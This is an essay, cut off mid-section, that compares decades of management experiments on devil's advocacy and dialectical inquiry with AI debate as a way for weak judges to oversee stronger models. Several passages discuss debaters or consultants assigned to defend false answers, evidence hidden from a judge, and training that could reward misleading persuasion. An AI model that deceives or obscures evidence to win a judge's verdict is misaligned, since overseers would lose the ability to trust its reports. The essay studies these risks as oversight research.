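# What decades of dialectical inquiry experiments predict about AI debate as oversight

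## Structured conflict in management research and debate between AI systems

In structured conflict, a company assigns somebody to attack a plan or argue for a different one before committing to it. Management researchers have studied this practice since 1969, in field studies with working managers and in experiments that mostly used students. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a less capable judge decides which is right.

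### Plans and their assumptions

A business plan rests on beliefs about customers, competitors and costs, which its writers often leave unstated. The management research began with this problem. In *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, Mason (1969) argued that a good planning technique should expose a plan's assumptions so that management can reconsider them, and should suggest new and more relevant ones. Mason found that existing techniques often failed to meet these requirements and proposed another, with a field study at RMK Abrasives as evidence.

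The proposal was dialectical inquiry, which takes its name and structure from Hegel's idea that a thesis conflicts with its opposite, the antithesis, to produce a synthesis. It suits problems where much of the difficulty is defining the problem. *An Empirical Investigation of Dialectical Inquiry in Group Problem-Solving Technologies* (Simko, 1992) gives the example of a company that keeps losing market share. If the real cause is an unmotivated sales force, reorganising to cut operating costs will be the wrong strategy, however well the managers carry it out.

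A single decision will serve to compare dialectical inquiry with its rivals. Suppose a company makes one product in one plant. Sales have risen for three years, the plant is nearly full, and four managers must decide whether to build a second. (Researchers have used much the same task: Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, had groups of students and managers set the plant investment of simulated firms.)

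Under the expert approach, the planning staff analyse the figures and send the managers one report, which recommends building and includes a sales forecast, a cost estimate and a schedule. The managers read it and decide. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* treats this as the traditional way of making strategic decisions. The forecast may depend entirely on the belief that recent growth will continue, but nobody is assigned to question that belief.

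Devil's advocacy gives somebody the job of criticizing a plan. Chanin and Shapiro (1982), in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, describe four steps: planners draw up a plan, present it at a briefing, hear management's critique and then produce a final version. In the handbook entry *Dialectical Approach*, a single appointed critic searches the proposal for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevancies, then either writes a report or confronts the plan's advocate while the decision makers watch. In the plant case, the critic might point out that a competitor had closed its factory for repairs during two of the three good years, and that the cost estimate leaves out the training of new workers. The critic need not say what the company should do instead. This leaves Mason's second requirement largely unmet, because showing what is wrong with a plan does not by itself supply better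 assumptions.

Dialectical inquiry requires a second plan. Simko's instructions, which follow an experiment that David Schweiger and colleagues published in 1986, divide the managers into two subgroups. The first writes down its recommendation to build, along with the assumptions, facts and data behind it. It might assume that customers have come to prefer the product, that no competitor can expand within three years, and that borrowing will stay cheap. The second subgroup waits for this list, then develops a counter-plan from contrary assumptions and the same data. It might attribute the sales figures to a temporary shortage elsewhere rather than to growing preference. It would therefore recommend building nothing and paying another manufacturer to handle the extra orders until the competitor returns.

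Each subgroup presents its case orally and in writing, and the two then debate. Each side is instructed to try to win, but the debate must end with a list of assumptions that both sides can accept, including any new ones raised along the way. The whole group then uses these assumptions to develop a new recommendation. For example, if everyone now agrees that the competitor will return but also that demand is growing in one distant region, the managers may decide to lease a small site there, an option in neither plan.

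The consensus approach has no appointed opponents. Each manager first works out a recommendation alone, and then all four discuss their recommendations. This is more disciplined than ordinary conversation because the rules Simko gave consensus groups guard against easy agreement. Members should not yield to pressure that has no logical basis, should treat differences of opinion as natural and helpful, and should suspect early agreement until they know the reasons for it. If all four managers favour the plant from the start, they may discover that two expect growth while the other two only want to replace old machinery. The group has reached consensus when every member can accept the decision as logical and feasible, even if some would have preferred another.

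In *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, Fjermestad (2019) counted 52 studies of these techniques in the fifty years after Mason's article. They mainly compare dialectical inquiry with devil's advocacy, or either of these with the expert and consensus approaches. In some studies the participants did the arguing themselves, and in others they only read prepared reports.

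### Supervising systems that know more

AI debate arose from a different problem. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of what the systems do, which works only as long as people are able to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of task. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when a machine performs them well. In the third kind, a person cannot tell a good result from a bad one because the flaw is too subtle to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be flawed, and so may the reply. Debate turns this chain of objections into a game. It is one method of scalable oversight, the general name for methods by which a less capable supervisor can supervise a more capable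 AI.

In a debate, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a shorter account for the general public, compares the judge to a jury that listens to expert witnesses. Irving and colleagues also compare debate to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good but can watch two champions play on from that move and read the score at the end.

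"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because by switching she concedes that Bob had a sufficient answer to Alaska. The agents do not list all the merits of both places, so the debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. The hope is that when both agents are strong, the outcome of that path is good evidence about the whole tree.

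Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources they require, gives this hope a precise form. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a procedure H that has to finish within a number of steps polynomial in the length of the question. If H must answer a question q alone, it can handle only the problems in the class P. If an AI may offer a piece of evidence x for H to check, the reach extends to the class NP. If an opponent may then make a reply y, the first debater wins under the condition

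∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

In words, there is a statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. Alice states how many primes there are up to some very large number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n rounds. The theorem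 assumes perfect play and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, and it does not establish that people can judge real debates.

### One question under three conditions

To test whether debate helps, experimenters need questions whose answers they already know. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common arrangement in which the AI systems have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. This gap in knowledge stands in for the gap in ability that will matter with more capable systems. Suppose the story is about a ship, and the question is why the captain turns back. The correct answer is that the fuel is running out, and the incorrect answer is that the crew has threatened mutiny.

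In direct answering, the judge sees the question and two answers and picks one without hearing any AI argument. A judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess, so over many questions about half of the picks will be right.

In consultancy, a single AI argues for one answer, which is randomly assigned to be right or wrong. Suppose the consultant is assigned the mutiny. It quotes a genuine passage in which the sailors curse the captain and explains how dangerous their mood had become. The judge may ask whether the captain ever mentions the crew's anger, and the consultant will reply with whatever best supports the mutiny. Then the judge decides. *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats consultancy as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the widely used method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. There too, the rater has no opposing system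 to listen to.

In a debate, a second copy of the AI argues for the fuel. When the first debater quotes the cursing sailors, the second can quote a line that places the quarrel a day after the ship turned round. The first may answer that the crew had been restless for weeks. The second then challenges the first to quote a supporting sentence, and the first has none. The experimenters' system verifies that the quotations come from the story, so the judge can rely on them, but the judge still has to work out from the exchange what they prove.

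An experiment of this sort assigns the sides, so one debater always has to defend a wrong answer. The 2018 proposal does not require this. Both agents may give the same answer, and neither is assigned to fool the judge. For experiments, however, Irving and colleagues also made one player honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy and agents should learn it through training.

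AI debate in this sense differs from cooperative "multi-agent debate", in which models exchange answers to improve their own output and have no judge to persuade. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites earlier work on this cooperative form.

### From a verdict to a training reward

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a method of training. The model debates a copy of itself, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so the verdict might give the winner +1 and the loser −1. A learning algorithm then uses these scores to make the model more likely to produce the kinds of statement that won and less likely to produce the kinds that lost. The improved model debates a copy of itself, and the cycle repeats.

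Human judges are too slow and expensive to rule on every debate, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model on a sample of human verdicts to predict how a person would rule. That model would then supply most of the rewards. After training, the debates can stop, and the model responds to a user's question with just its opening answer, which the earlier debates should have made honest.

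The risk lies in that last step, because it rewards whatever arguments persuaded the judge. If misleading arguments win often enough, the same algorithm will produce a model that is good at making them.

### The central claim

The proposal thus depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Their reasoning is that a lie has to fit all the facts around it. They give the example of two people who can see a photograph of a cat and a judge who cannot. Alice says a small rectangle in the photograph contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the animal is a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or the bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to invent something new for every reply, until the dispute narrows to a single pixel, which Alice is allowed to reveal.

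This is a hypothesis, and Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their own evidence was slight, consisting of informal games with such photographs and one experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which debate raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls a close variant of the claim the central assumption of debate. It asks whether the assumption holds for statements that nobody can easily check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If the judge already believes the false answer, the honest debater may have no argument that will change the judge's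 mind.

By then, management researchers had been measuring how people respond to organised opposition for decades. They had asked whether it makes judgments more accurate, whether it reveals assumptions that a single report would leave hidden, and whether participants are satisfied with the result. Which of their findings carry over when the opponents are AI systems and the decision maker is a judge who knows less than either of them?

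## How far the two kinds of procedure correspond

Findings about dialectical inquiry can carry over only to AI procedures that resemble it. Each of the four management procedures has a rough counterpart in scalable oversight research. Consultancy resembles the expert approach, and two-sided debate resembles dialectical inquiry. Devil's advocacy resembles a protocol in which one model answers a question, a second model looks only for faults in the answer, and a judge decides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) proposes this protocol as a substitute for full debate that requires less computation. In its experiments on code and logic problems, removing the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judge's performance, and a single independent critique supplied most of the benefit. The consensus approach has the least similar counterpart, a panel of judges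 who must all agree before their verdict counts.

| Management procedure | Nearest AI procedure | What they share | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert approach | Consultancy | One adviser argues for one course, without an opponent | The planning staff recommend what they believe; the consultant may have to defend a wrong answer |
| Devil's advocacy | Answer and critic | One side proposes, the other finds fault and owes no alternative | The planners revise the plan after the critique; the judge only accepts or rejects the answer |
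| Dialectical inquiry | Two-sided debate | Two opposed cases draw on the same material | The managers write a new plan; the judge picks one of the two answers |
| Consensus approach | Panel of judges who must agree | Several people must accept one outcome | Group members develop the plan themselves; panel members rule on other people's arguments |

The expert and the consultant have different incentives, which affects every comparison with them. A company's planning staff normally have no reason to hide evidence from the managers, but a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that when people play the consultant, many of the judge's errors happen because the consultant obscures the relevant evidence. A procedure that beats consultancy has beaten an often dishonest adviser, which is weak evidence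 that it would beat a competent and sincere one.

Dialectical inquiry and AI debate also began with different purposes. Ian Mitroff, who developed dialectical inquiry with Mason, wrote that neither group should set out to convince the other that its position is true, and that each should come to see why the other views the situation as it does. Simko quotes this passage but told each side to try to win, which brought the exercise closer to AI debate.

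Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry become hard to tell apart when a question has only two possible answers, because arguing against one amounts to arguing for the other. If the judge must decide whether mutiny or fuel turned a ship back, a critic who persuades the judge that it wasn't mutiny has in effect argued that it was fuel. When a question is open-ended, refuting one answer leaves several others. Managers persuaded that a second plant is a mistake, for example, must still decide whether to lease, subcontract or do nothing. The long dispute over which management procedure is better therefore matters most to AI debate on open-ended questions.

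### Arguing and listening

The largest difference is in what the decision maker does. In studies of active participation, the people who argue also make the decision. Chanin (1983), in *An Empirical Examination of Conflict- and Nonconflict-Oriented Problem-Solving Technologies*, gave each vice president of a simulated firm the same figures and had each draw up a plan from different assumptions. The vice presidents each presented their plan for three or four minutes, discussed the merits of all the plans, then agreed on one set of assumptions and wrote the final plan. Participants also both argued and decided in David Schweiger's group experiments, the best known in the field.

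In studies of passive participation, the decision maker receives arguments that someone else prepared. The participants in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* read the opposing material or watched it on videotape, then wrote recommendations for a company described in a case. A judge of AI debate has nearly the same role. The judge reads a transcript and may question the debaters, but has no side to defend.

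Arguing about a problem is a way of working on it. A manager who has to defend a forecast must look for the evidence behind it and hear colleagues attack it. If groups that argue make better decisions, the improvement may come from that work, in which case a judge who only reads the resulting arguments would not get it.

Fjermestad found a division of this kind in the 52 studies. The case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, whereas the experiments favour devil's advocacy, and the effects vary with the type of participation. The division is hard to interpret because the two groups of studies differ in several ways at once. The field studies used managers instead of students, usually had somebody in charge, and dealt with the participants' own company, while many experiments had no leader and only supplied reports to read.

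Two experiments help separate these influences. In *A critical view of dialectical inquiry as a tool in strategic planning*, Cosier and Aplin (1980) randomly assigned 32 planners from the charity United Way of America to dialectical inquiry or one of three other conditions. The planners who used dialectical inquiry generally wrote worse reports. Inexperience cannot explain the result, since they were professionals, but according to Simko they received the material by mail and worked alone.

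*A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) did nearly the reverse. In it, 94 students ran 24 simulated firms for twelve business quarters and argued for their own plans. All six firms that used a dialectical method finished in the top half of their industry, compared with three of the six that used devil's advocacy. Return on investment averaged 16.1% for the dialectical firms and 13.8% for the others.

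Dialectical inquiry did badly among professionals who read, but well among students who argued. This suggests, only tentatively, that participation explains the difference better than professional experience does. The tasks also differed, each condition had only six firms, and Chanin and colleagues used their own version of the method, with three competing plans instead of two. The lead of devil's advocacy in the experiments is also uncertain. A 1989 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk, one of the main experimenters, found neither method superior, according to Simko.

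### The dispute over what counts as dialectical inquiry

Mason and Mitroff saw dialectical inquiry as a way of learning in which people with a stake in the outcome argue intensely and discover options that none of them had brought to the meeting. They did not accept that reading two prepared reports counted as dialectical inquiry.

Their best argument is that the experiments tested the method on a kind of problem it was not designed for. Mitroff and Emshoff (1979), in *On Strategic Assumption-Making*, intended it for ill-structured problems and held that well-structured ones need something very different. Chanin pointed out that Richard Cosier and his fellow experimenters tested individuals instead of groups, left out the structured debate, and asked for financial predictions. A prediction task already specifies the problem and the form of the answer, so a method for working out what the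 problem is has little to contribute. Its failure on such a task would not show that it fails on a company's real problems.

In *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* (1978), Cosier, Ruble and Aplin pointed out that the field studies had reported favourable reactions to the method but had not shown better plans or better objective performance. Chanin and colleagues disagreed with Cosier about which method was better, but they made much the same criticism. They said the field studies had no control groups, reported no statistics, and measured success by the opinions of participants or researchers. Participants may feel they have learned a lot from a day of argument even if their plan has not improved.

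Mitroff and Mason answered that policy and planning largely could not be studied with traditional experiments. Cosier (1981), in *Further Thoughts on Dialectical Inquiry*, rejected this and insisted that the field needed controlled experiments. Cosier (1983), in *Approaches for the experimental examination of the dialectic*, set out the experimental programme's own assumptions, which were that researchers can create a dialectic under controlled conditions and that it should be judged by whether it produces better decisions. Mitroff and Mason's doubts about the first assumption were reasonable. But if no comparison with another method can count against dialectical inquiry, managers cannot learn whether it is worth the effort.

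Mason's original field study also weakens the claim that an experiment is disqualified if its participants only listen to the debate. In Simko's account, the company's executives had already divided into two strongly opposed groups. Mason then presented both sides himself, using the same company data to support each plan. Unlike an experimenter's students, the executives knew the business and would have to live with the decision, but they only watched the debate and wrote a new plan afterwards.

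Mason and Mitroff objected that the laboratory studies had not tested dialectical inquiry, because each participant read prepared arguments alone and had a short list of possible answers. A judge in an AI debate works under similar conditions. The passive experiments are therefore the closer guide to AI debate, even if the objection was right, and in those experiments the two-sided procedure tended to do worse than the single critic.

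### The argument for transfer

Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as showing that both techniques improve group performance over the expert approach. To conclude from this that opposition will help a judge of AI debate, one needs three premises:

1. Opposition helped through some mechanism in the people who made the decision.
2. A judge of AI debate has that mechanism too.
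3. Nothing in the new setting reverses its effect.

How far the two kinds of procedure correspond depends largely on how structured opposition affected people's decisions. It may have made them less swayed by a confident recommendation. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, devil's advocacy reduced the influence of an expert report on people's final recommendations, while dialectical inquiry did not. Those people had only read or watched the arguments, so a judge in an AI debate could plausibly respond in the same way. Psychological research cited by Zhang and colleagues gives some further support, suggesting that people are better at evaluating arguments presented to them than at scrutinising their own.

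Another possible explanation is that group members pool their abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with that of its individual members. Groups that used dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and consensus groups did not. Schweiger and Sandberg concluded that formal opposition makes better use of members' abilities. A lone judge has no one to pool abilities with. If pooling explains most of the benefit in groups, the premise that the same mechanism works in a judge is false, and the group experiments predict very little about AI debate.

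The knowledge gap between debaters and judge threatens the argument even if opposition works by helping the judge resist a confident recommendation. Dialectical inquiry assumes that both sides work from the same data, and the managers who decide can usually consult it too. A judge who can't may simply take the critic's word. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* paired debaters with weaker judges in five combinations and found a significant gain over consultancy in three. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two combinations, judges verified claims less often once a critic joined, by tens of percentage points. The critic's opposition seems to have replaced the judge's own checking, which a devil's advocate is supposed to encourage.

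A gap in ability can also make opposition more useful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studied training with ratings from an AI model, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible response to under fifty words. Its verdicts were then more reliable when an opponent replied to the first player, and more reliable still when the first player spoke again. The trained model's accuracy followed the same order. Preliminary experiments with a judge of ordinary strength found no advantage in the extra turn. However, the weakened judge was worse at reasoning, which is a different handicap from not having seen the evidence.

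AI debate has to end in a verdict, so it loses part of what dialectical inquiry offered. Managers can combine two plans into a third, which a judge can't usefully do with two answers to a factual question. Even Mitroff, in a passage Simko quotes, recommended dialectical inquiry for finding new alternatives and thought that experimentation might be best for choosing among them once the list was reasonably complete. Debate also loses an advantage that Cosier and Schwenk suggested for devil's advocacy, because it forces the judge to choose between two sides. They thought devil's advocacy worked because it did not push planners to choose between two contradictory plans, which left them freer to form assumptions from the data.

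The participants' incentives also differ. Chanin and Shapiro built a "vested interest" into their business game by giving each student a stake in the group's decision and a chance to influence it. In Chanin's later experiment, a student could earn up to one point per decision individually and up to two per quarter if the team finished first. A vice president who talked the others into a bad plan therefore risked losing points too. Debaters trained to win, by contrast, gain from a wrong verdict in their favour. Irving and colleagues intended this rivalry to serve the same purpose as a shared stake, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Whether this works depends on whether the judge can recognise those errors when a debater points them out.

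### An informed colleague and an informed stranger

Opposition creates doubt, and doubt can fall on right answers as well as wrong ones. Some arithmetic shows when it pays. Suppose a judge would accept every answer if nobody objected, and that a fraction r of the answers are right. Now a critic attacks every answer. The judge rejects a fraction p of the wrong answers and a fraction q of the right ones. Accuracy changes from r to

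r(1 − q) + (1 − r)p,

so the critic helps only if (1 − r)p is greater than rq. Take a critic who leads the judge to reject 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half the answers are right, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. If nine in ten are right, it falls from 90% to 78%. The same critic can thus improve on a consultant who is wrong half the time and do harm when set against a good planning staff.

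The first case is a critic among equally informed colleagues. In the plant example, the critic and the other managers have the same trade reports, and the managers can look up whether the competitor's factory really closed. They will probably find any mistake the critic makes, so they can reject bad forecasts without rejecting many good ones. A wrong decision would also hurt them as well as the critic. All three premises look sound here, so by this argument a critic should help an AI judge who has access to everything the debaters know.

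The AI evidence does not support this very well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes earlier results on debate as mixed, with null effects especially when the judge could see all the information. This is probably because such a judge can work through the problem alone, so a critic that is no better at it adds nothing. The managers also had the trade reports, but they had been given a confident forecast and so had no reason to read them.

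Suppose a debater has read the story of the ship and the judge has not. The debater casts doubt on the mutiny with a point about when the quarrel took place, but the judge cannot check the story, and the opponent can raise an equally plausible doubt about the fuel. If the judge cannot tell which doubt is better founded, p and q are equal. With half the answers right at the start, accuracy then stays at 50%, even if the debate makes the judge less attached to a single recommendation.

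Yet debate can help when the judge knows less. Zhang and colleagues cite three sets of experiments in which judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy, where the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. In the story task, the opponent can add verified quotations, which give the judge information as well as reasons to doubt. This benefit may have little to do with the mechanism that worked on the managers.

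Management research on "hidden profiles" is a closer parallel to this. In a hidden profile, each team member has a clue to the best choice that no one else has. *Uncovering hidden profiles* tested devil's advocacy in such teams, which often fail because members do not share what only they know. In the ship debate, one side has a reason to hide its clue, and the judge must rely on the other side to reveal it.

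## Prediction accuracy after reading opposed reports

In the management experiments closest to AI debate, each participant read prepared reports and then predicted a number. Some read only an expert's report, some also read a critique of it, and others read the expert's report along with one that argued the opposite. The experimenters knew the correct number, so they could measure accuracy directly instead of asking judges whether a plan looked sensible. Richard Cosier, Charles Schwenk and their colleagues did much of this work, beginning in the late 1970s.

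### The cue-prediction task

The task comes from psychology, where it goes by the name of multiple-cue probability learning. A participant sees several indicators, or cues, and uses them to predict a quantity that they only partly determine. Chanin and Shapiro, who were critics of these experiments, describe the version that Cosier and colleagues used. Participants predicted a company's price/earnings ratio, which is the price of a share divided by the company's profit per share. They had three cues to work from:

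- the current ratio, which compares short-term assets with short-term debts and so measures liquidity
- inventory turnover, which measures how quickly the company sells and replaces its stock
- the debt-to-equity ratio, which compares what the company has borrowed with what its owners have put in

Before the experiment, the experimenter chooses a rule that connects the cues to the ratio. The rule gives each cue a weight and usually adds random variation, so even someone who knew the weights could not predict the ratio perfectly. Simko notes that the experimenter can control how uncertain the task is by setting how much of the ratio's variation the cues explain.

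The participant then reads the advice. An expert's report is in effect a recommended set of weights, because the expert argues that some cues matter more than others. A critique contains objections to those weights but no alternative, while a counter-plan contains a different set. Next the participant predicts each company's ratio from its cues, one company at a time. People in such tasks typically learn the true figure after each prediction, so they can improve as they go. At the end the experimenter compares the predictions with the true values.

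### An invented example

Suppose that each cue is a score from 0 to 10, with 10 the healthiest, and that the experimenter has made the ratio depend mostly on turnover:

ratio = 0.2 × liquidity + 1.2 × turnover + 0.6 × debt score

The example leaves out the random variation. The expert believes that investors care most about liquidity, so he or she swaps the weights for liquidity and turnover. One company scores 9 on liquidity, 3 on turnover and 1 on debt. The expert's weights give a ratio of 10.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 12, but the true ratio is 1.8 + 3.6 + 0.6 = 6, so a reader who trusts the expert is wrong by 6.

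Another reader also receives a critique, in which the critic points out that several companies with plenty of cash had low ratios last year and that the expert gave no reason for treating turnover as unimportant. The reader decides to weight liquidity and turnover equally, at 0.7 each, and predicts 6.3 + 2.1 + 0.6 = 9. The critique has halved the error, although the critic never suggested better weights.

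A third reader receives the expert's report and a counter-plan that argues for turnover. If this reader adopts the counter-plan, the prediction is exactly right. But nobody has told the reader which report to adopt, and the counter-plan is accurate here only because turnover is the main cause in this example. The following table shows each reader's error for the same company when the experimenter chooses other rules. In the last row, debt has a weight of 1.6 and the other two cues have weights of 0.2 each.

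| What the ratio mostly depends on | True ratio | Reader follows the expert | Reader of the critique weights both cues equally | Reader adopts the counter-plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidity (the expert is right) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Turnover (the counter-plan is right) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Liquidity and turnover equally (neither is right) | 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Debt (neither is right) | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

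A reader who cannot tell which report is better and picks one at random has an average error of 3 in each of the first two rows. That average is no worse than the critique reader's, but half of the time the error is 6. If large errors do disproportionate harm, as they often do in business, picking at random is the worse policy, because its average squared error is 18, against 9 for the middle position. A reader of two reports could also take the middle position, so the question is whether reading two contradictory plans leads people to do that or to take a side.

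Over many companies, a second influence comes in. Let r be the correlation between a reader's predictions and the true ratios. If the reader combines the cues by adding them up, and any lapses have nothing to do with the random variation in the ratio, then

r = G × R₁ × R₂.

Here R₁ is the correlation that somebody with perfect weights would achieve, G measures how closely the reader's weights match the true ones, and R₂ measures how consistently the reader applies them. Advice can change G and R₂ but not R₁. Suppose that R₁ is 0.8, that turnover matters most, and that the three cues vary equally and independently. A consistent reader would have a G of 0.46 and a correlation of 0.37 after following the mistaken expert, and a G of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.68 after moving to equal weights. If the critique also left the reader hesitant, so that the weights changed from one company to the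 next, some of this gain would disappear, but the critique would still help as long as R₂ stayed above about 0.54.

When the expert is right, the same critique lowers a consistent reader's correlation from 0.80 to 0.68. This loss is smaller than the gain when the expert is wrong, so here the critique raises the correlation on average unless the expert is right nearly three-quarters of the time or more.

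### What the experiments found

Chanin and Shapiro summarise four laboratory studies, including Cosier's 1978 experiment, *The effects of three potential aids for making strategic decisions on prediction accuracy*. They report that dialectical inquiry was inferior to, or at best as effective as, devil's advocacy and the expert approach. The comparison with the expert approach is more damaging to dialectical inquiry, because the work of preparing a second report is wasted if the reader gains nothing from it.

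Schwenk and Cosier (1980) used the same kind of task in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*. According to Simko, 96 undergraduate business students predicted price/earnings ratios from the three cues after reading a plan, a plan and a critique, or a plan and a counter-plan. Schwenk and Cosier explained the results by suggesting that a critique spares people the choice between two plans. In the invented example, this is the difference between moving to the middle and adopting somebody else's weights. The explanation is plausible, but accuracy scores alone cannot confirm it. A direct test would estimate each participant's weights from their predictions and check whether readers of two reports cluster around one report's weights or the other's.

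In other experiments, people valued opposing advice but did not predict any better after reading it. Simko describes a study in which 84 MBA students made three sets of predictions from cues. The experimenters arranged for the advice to conflict in some trials, and in others it more or less agreed. The students considered the conflicting advice more helpful, but their accuracy did not differ significantly, so their opinions alone would have given the false impression that conflict improved their predictions.

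A second study by the same team used a task closer to running a business. In *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems*, as Simko describes it, 108 undergraduates managed a small shop that sold two products, making eight rounds of decisions about price, product mix, advertising and promotion. After the second round, one group received a plan, another a plan and a critique, and another a plan and a counter-plan, while a control group received no planning information. The group that read the critique made more profit than the other two groups that received plans, and it made more than the control group in two of three markets.

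Schwenk's 1982 study of inquiry methods and tolerance of ambiguity helps to explain these results, because it added a condition in which participants read both a critique and a counter-plan. Together with the other three conditions, this makes a simple grid:

| | No counter-plan | Counter-plan |
|---|---|---|
| **No critique** | Expert approach | Dialectical inquiry |
| **Critique** | Devil's advocacy | Combined condition |

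Simko reports that the two conditions with a critique did better than the two without one, so the benefit seems to have come from the critique and not from the counter-plan alone. Simko also notes that Chanin and Shapiro objected to the earlier experiments, arguing that Cosier and Schwenk's version of dialectical inquiry gave people two proposals with no critique of either, although devil's advocacy included one. In Chanin and Shapiro's view, Schwenk's combined condition only restored the critique that dialectical inquiry should have had from the start.

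The objection matters for AI debate because an AI debater normally defends one answer and also attacks the other, so a judge reads two cases and two critiques. This is closer to Schwenk's combined condition than to two opposed reports alone. The poor record of dialectical inquiry among readers is therefore a reasonable guide to debates in which each side makes one statement and never replies, but a worse guide to debates with rebuttals, for which Schwenk's result is more encouraging.

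### When neither report is right

A fair experiment with two reports has to vary the hidden rule, because the result can depend on which report the experimenter has made correct. Dialectical inquiry would look excellent if the counter-plan always matched the rule, and opposition of any kind would look useless if the expert's report always did.

The shop experiment did this to some extent, because the experimenters set up three markets that worked in different ways and didn't tell the students. Simko reports that students given devil's advocacy earned more in all three than those given dialectical inquiry or the expert approach, so their lead did not depend on a plan happening to suit one market. But they did not earn more than students who received no advice. Some of the students without advice may have learned more about the market from their own results than the others did from a planner's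 report.

Cosier's 1980 experiment, *Inquiry method, goal difficulty, and context effects on performance*, used three decision contexts and three levels of goal difficulty. Across all contexts, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry did not differ significantly, but context appeared to matter when participants used dialectical inquiry. This would be expected if readers of two reports tend to adopt one of them. In the first two rows of the invented table, a reader who adopts the counter-plan is off by 6 in one row and 0 in the other, while a reader of the critique is off by 3 in both. Other differences between the contexts could also explain the finding. The order in which participants met the contexts also mattered, so they may have carried habits from one into the next.

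Devil's advocacy has its clearest theoretical advantage when both reports are wrong. In *Dialectical Inquiry in Strategic Planning* (1981), Cosier suggested that planners might get the benefits of examining their assumptions without specifying an alternative course of action. In the last row of the table, the ratio depends mostly on debt, which neither report emphasises. A reader who has seen one report argue for liquidity and the other for turnover may assume that one of them must be right. A reader who has only been told that the expert's case is weak may go back to the figures and notice the debt. The advantage exists only if the critique has this effect, and in the table the reader of the critique made the larger error.

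Working planners reacted differently to opposed reports. Cosier and Aplin had judges rate the planning reports that United Way planners wrote, and the judges found a significantly more appropriate degree of risk in those from the devil's advocacy condition. Simko adds that the plans from the dialectical condition showed too little willingness to take risks. Planners who could not decide between two contradictory reports may have chosen whatever looked safest. These were ratings, not accuracy scores, so they don't establish how opposed reports affect prediction. A prediction task could hide the same response, though, because a retreat to the middle can look like good judgment whenever the truth happens to lie between the reports.

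Most AI debate experiments cannot detect any of this, because they give the judge two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose the captain in the ship story turned back because of a storm warning, and both debaters are wrong. A judge who has to choose between them will be wrong too, however well the debate exposes the weaknesses on each side. To study this case, experimenters would have to include questions on which both answers are false and let the judge reject both.

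### The order of the reports

When Schweiger and Finger (1984) wrote *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, much of the research comparing the two methods had used the cue-prediction task, with equivocal results. Their own results indicated that the order of presentation might affect what readers did, and they concluded that this raised serious questions about how earlier experimenters had put the two methods into practice.

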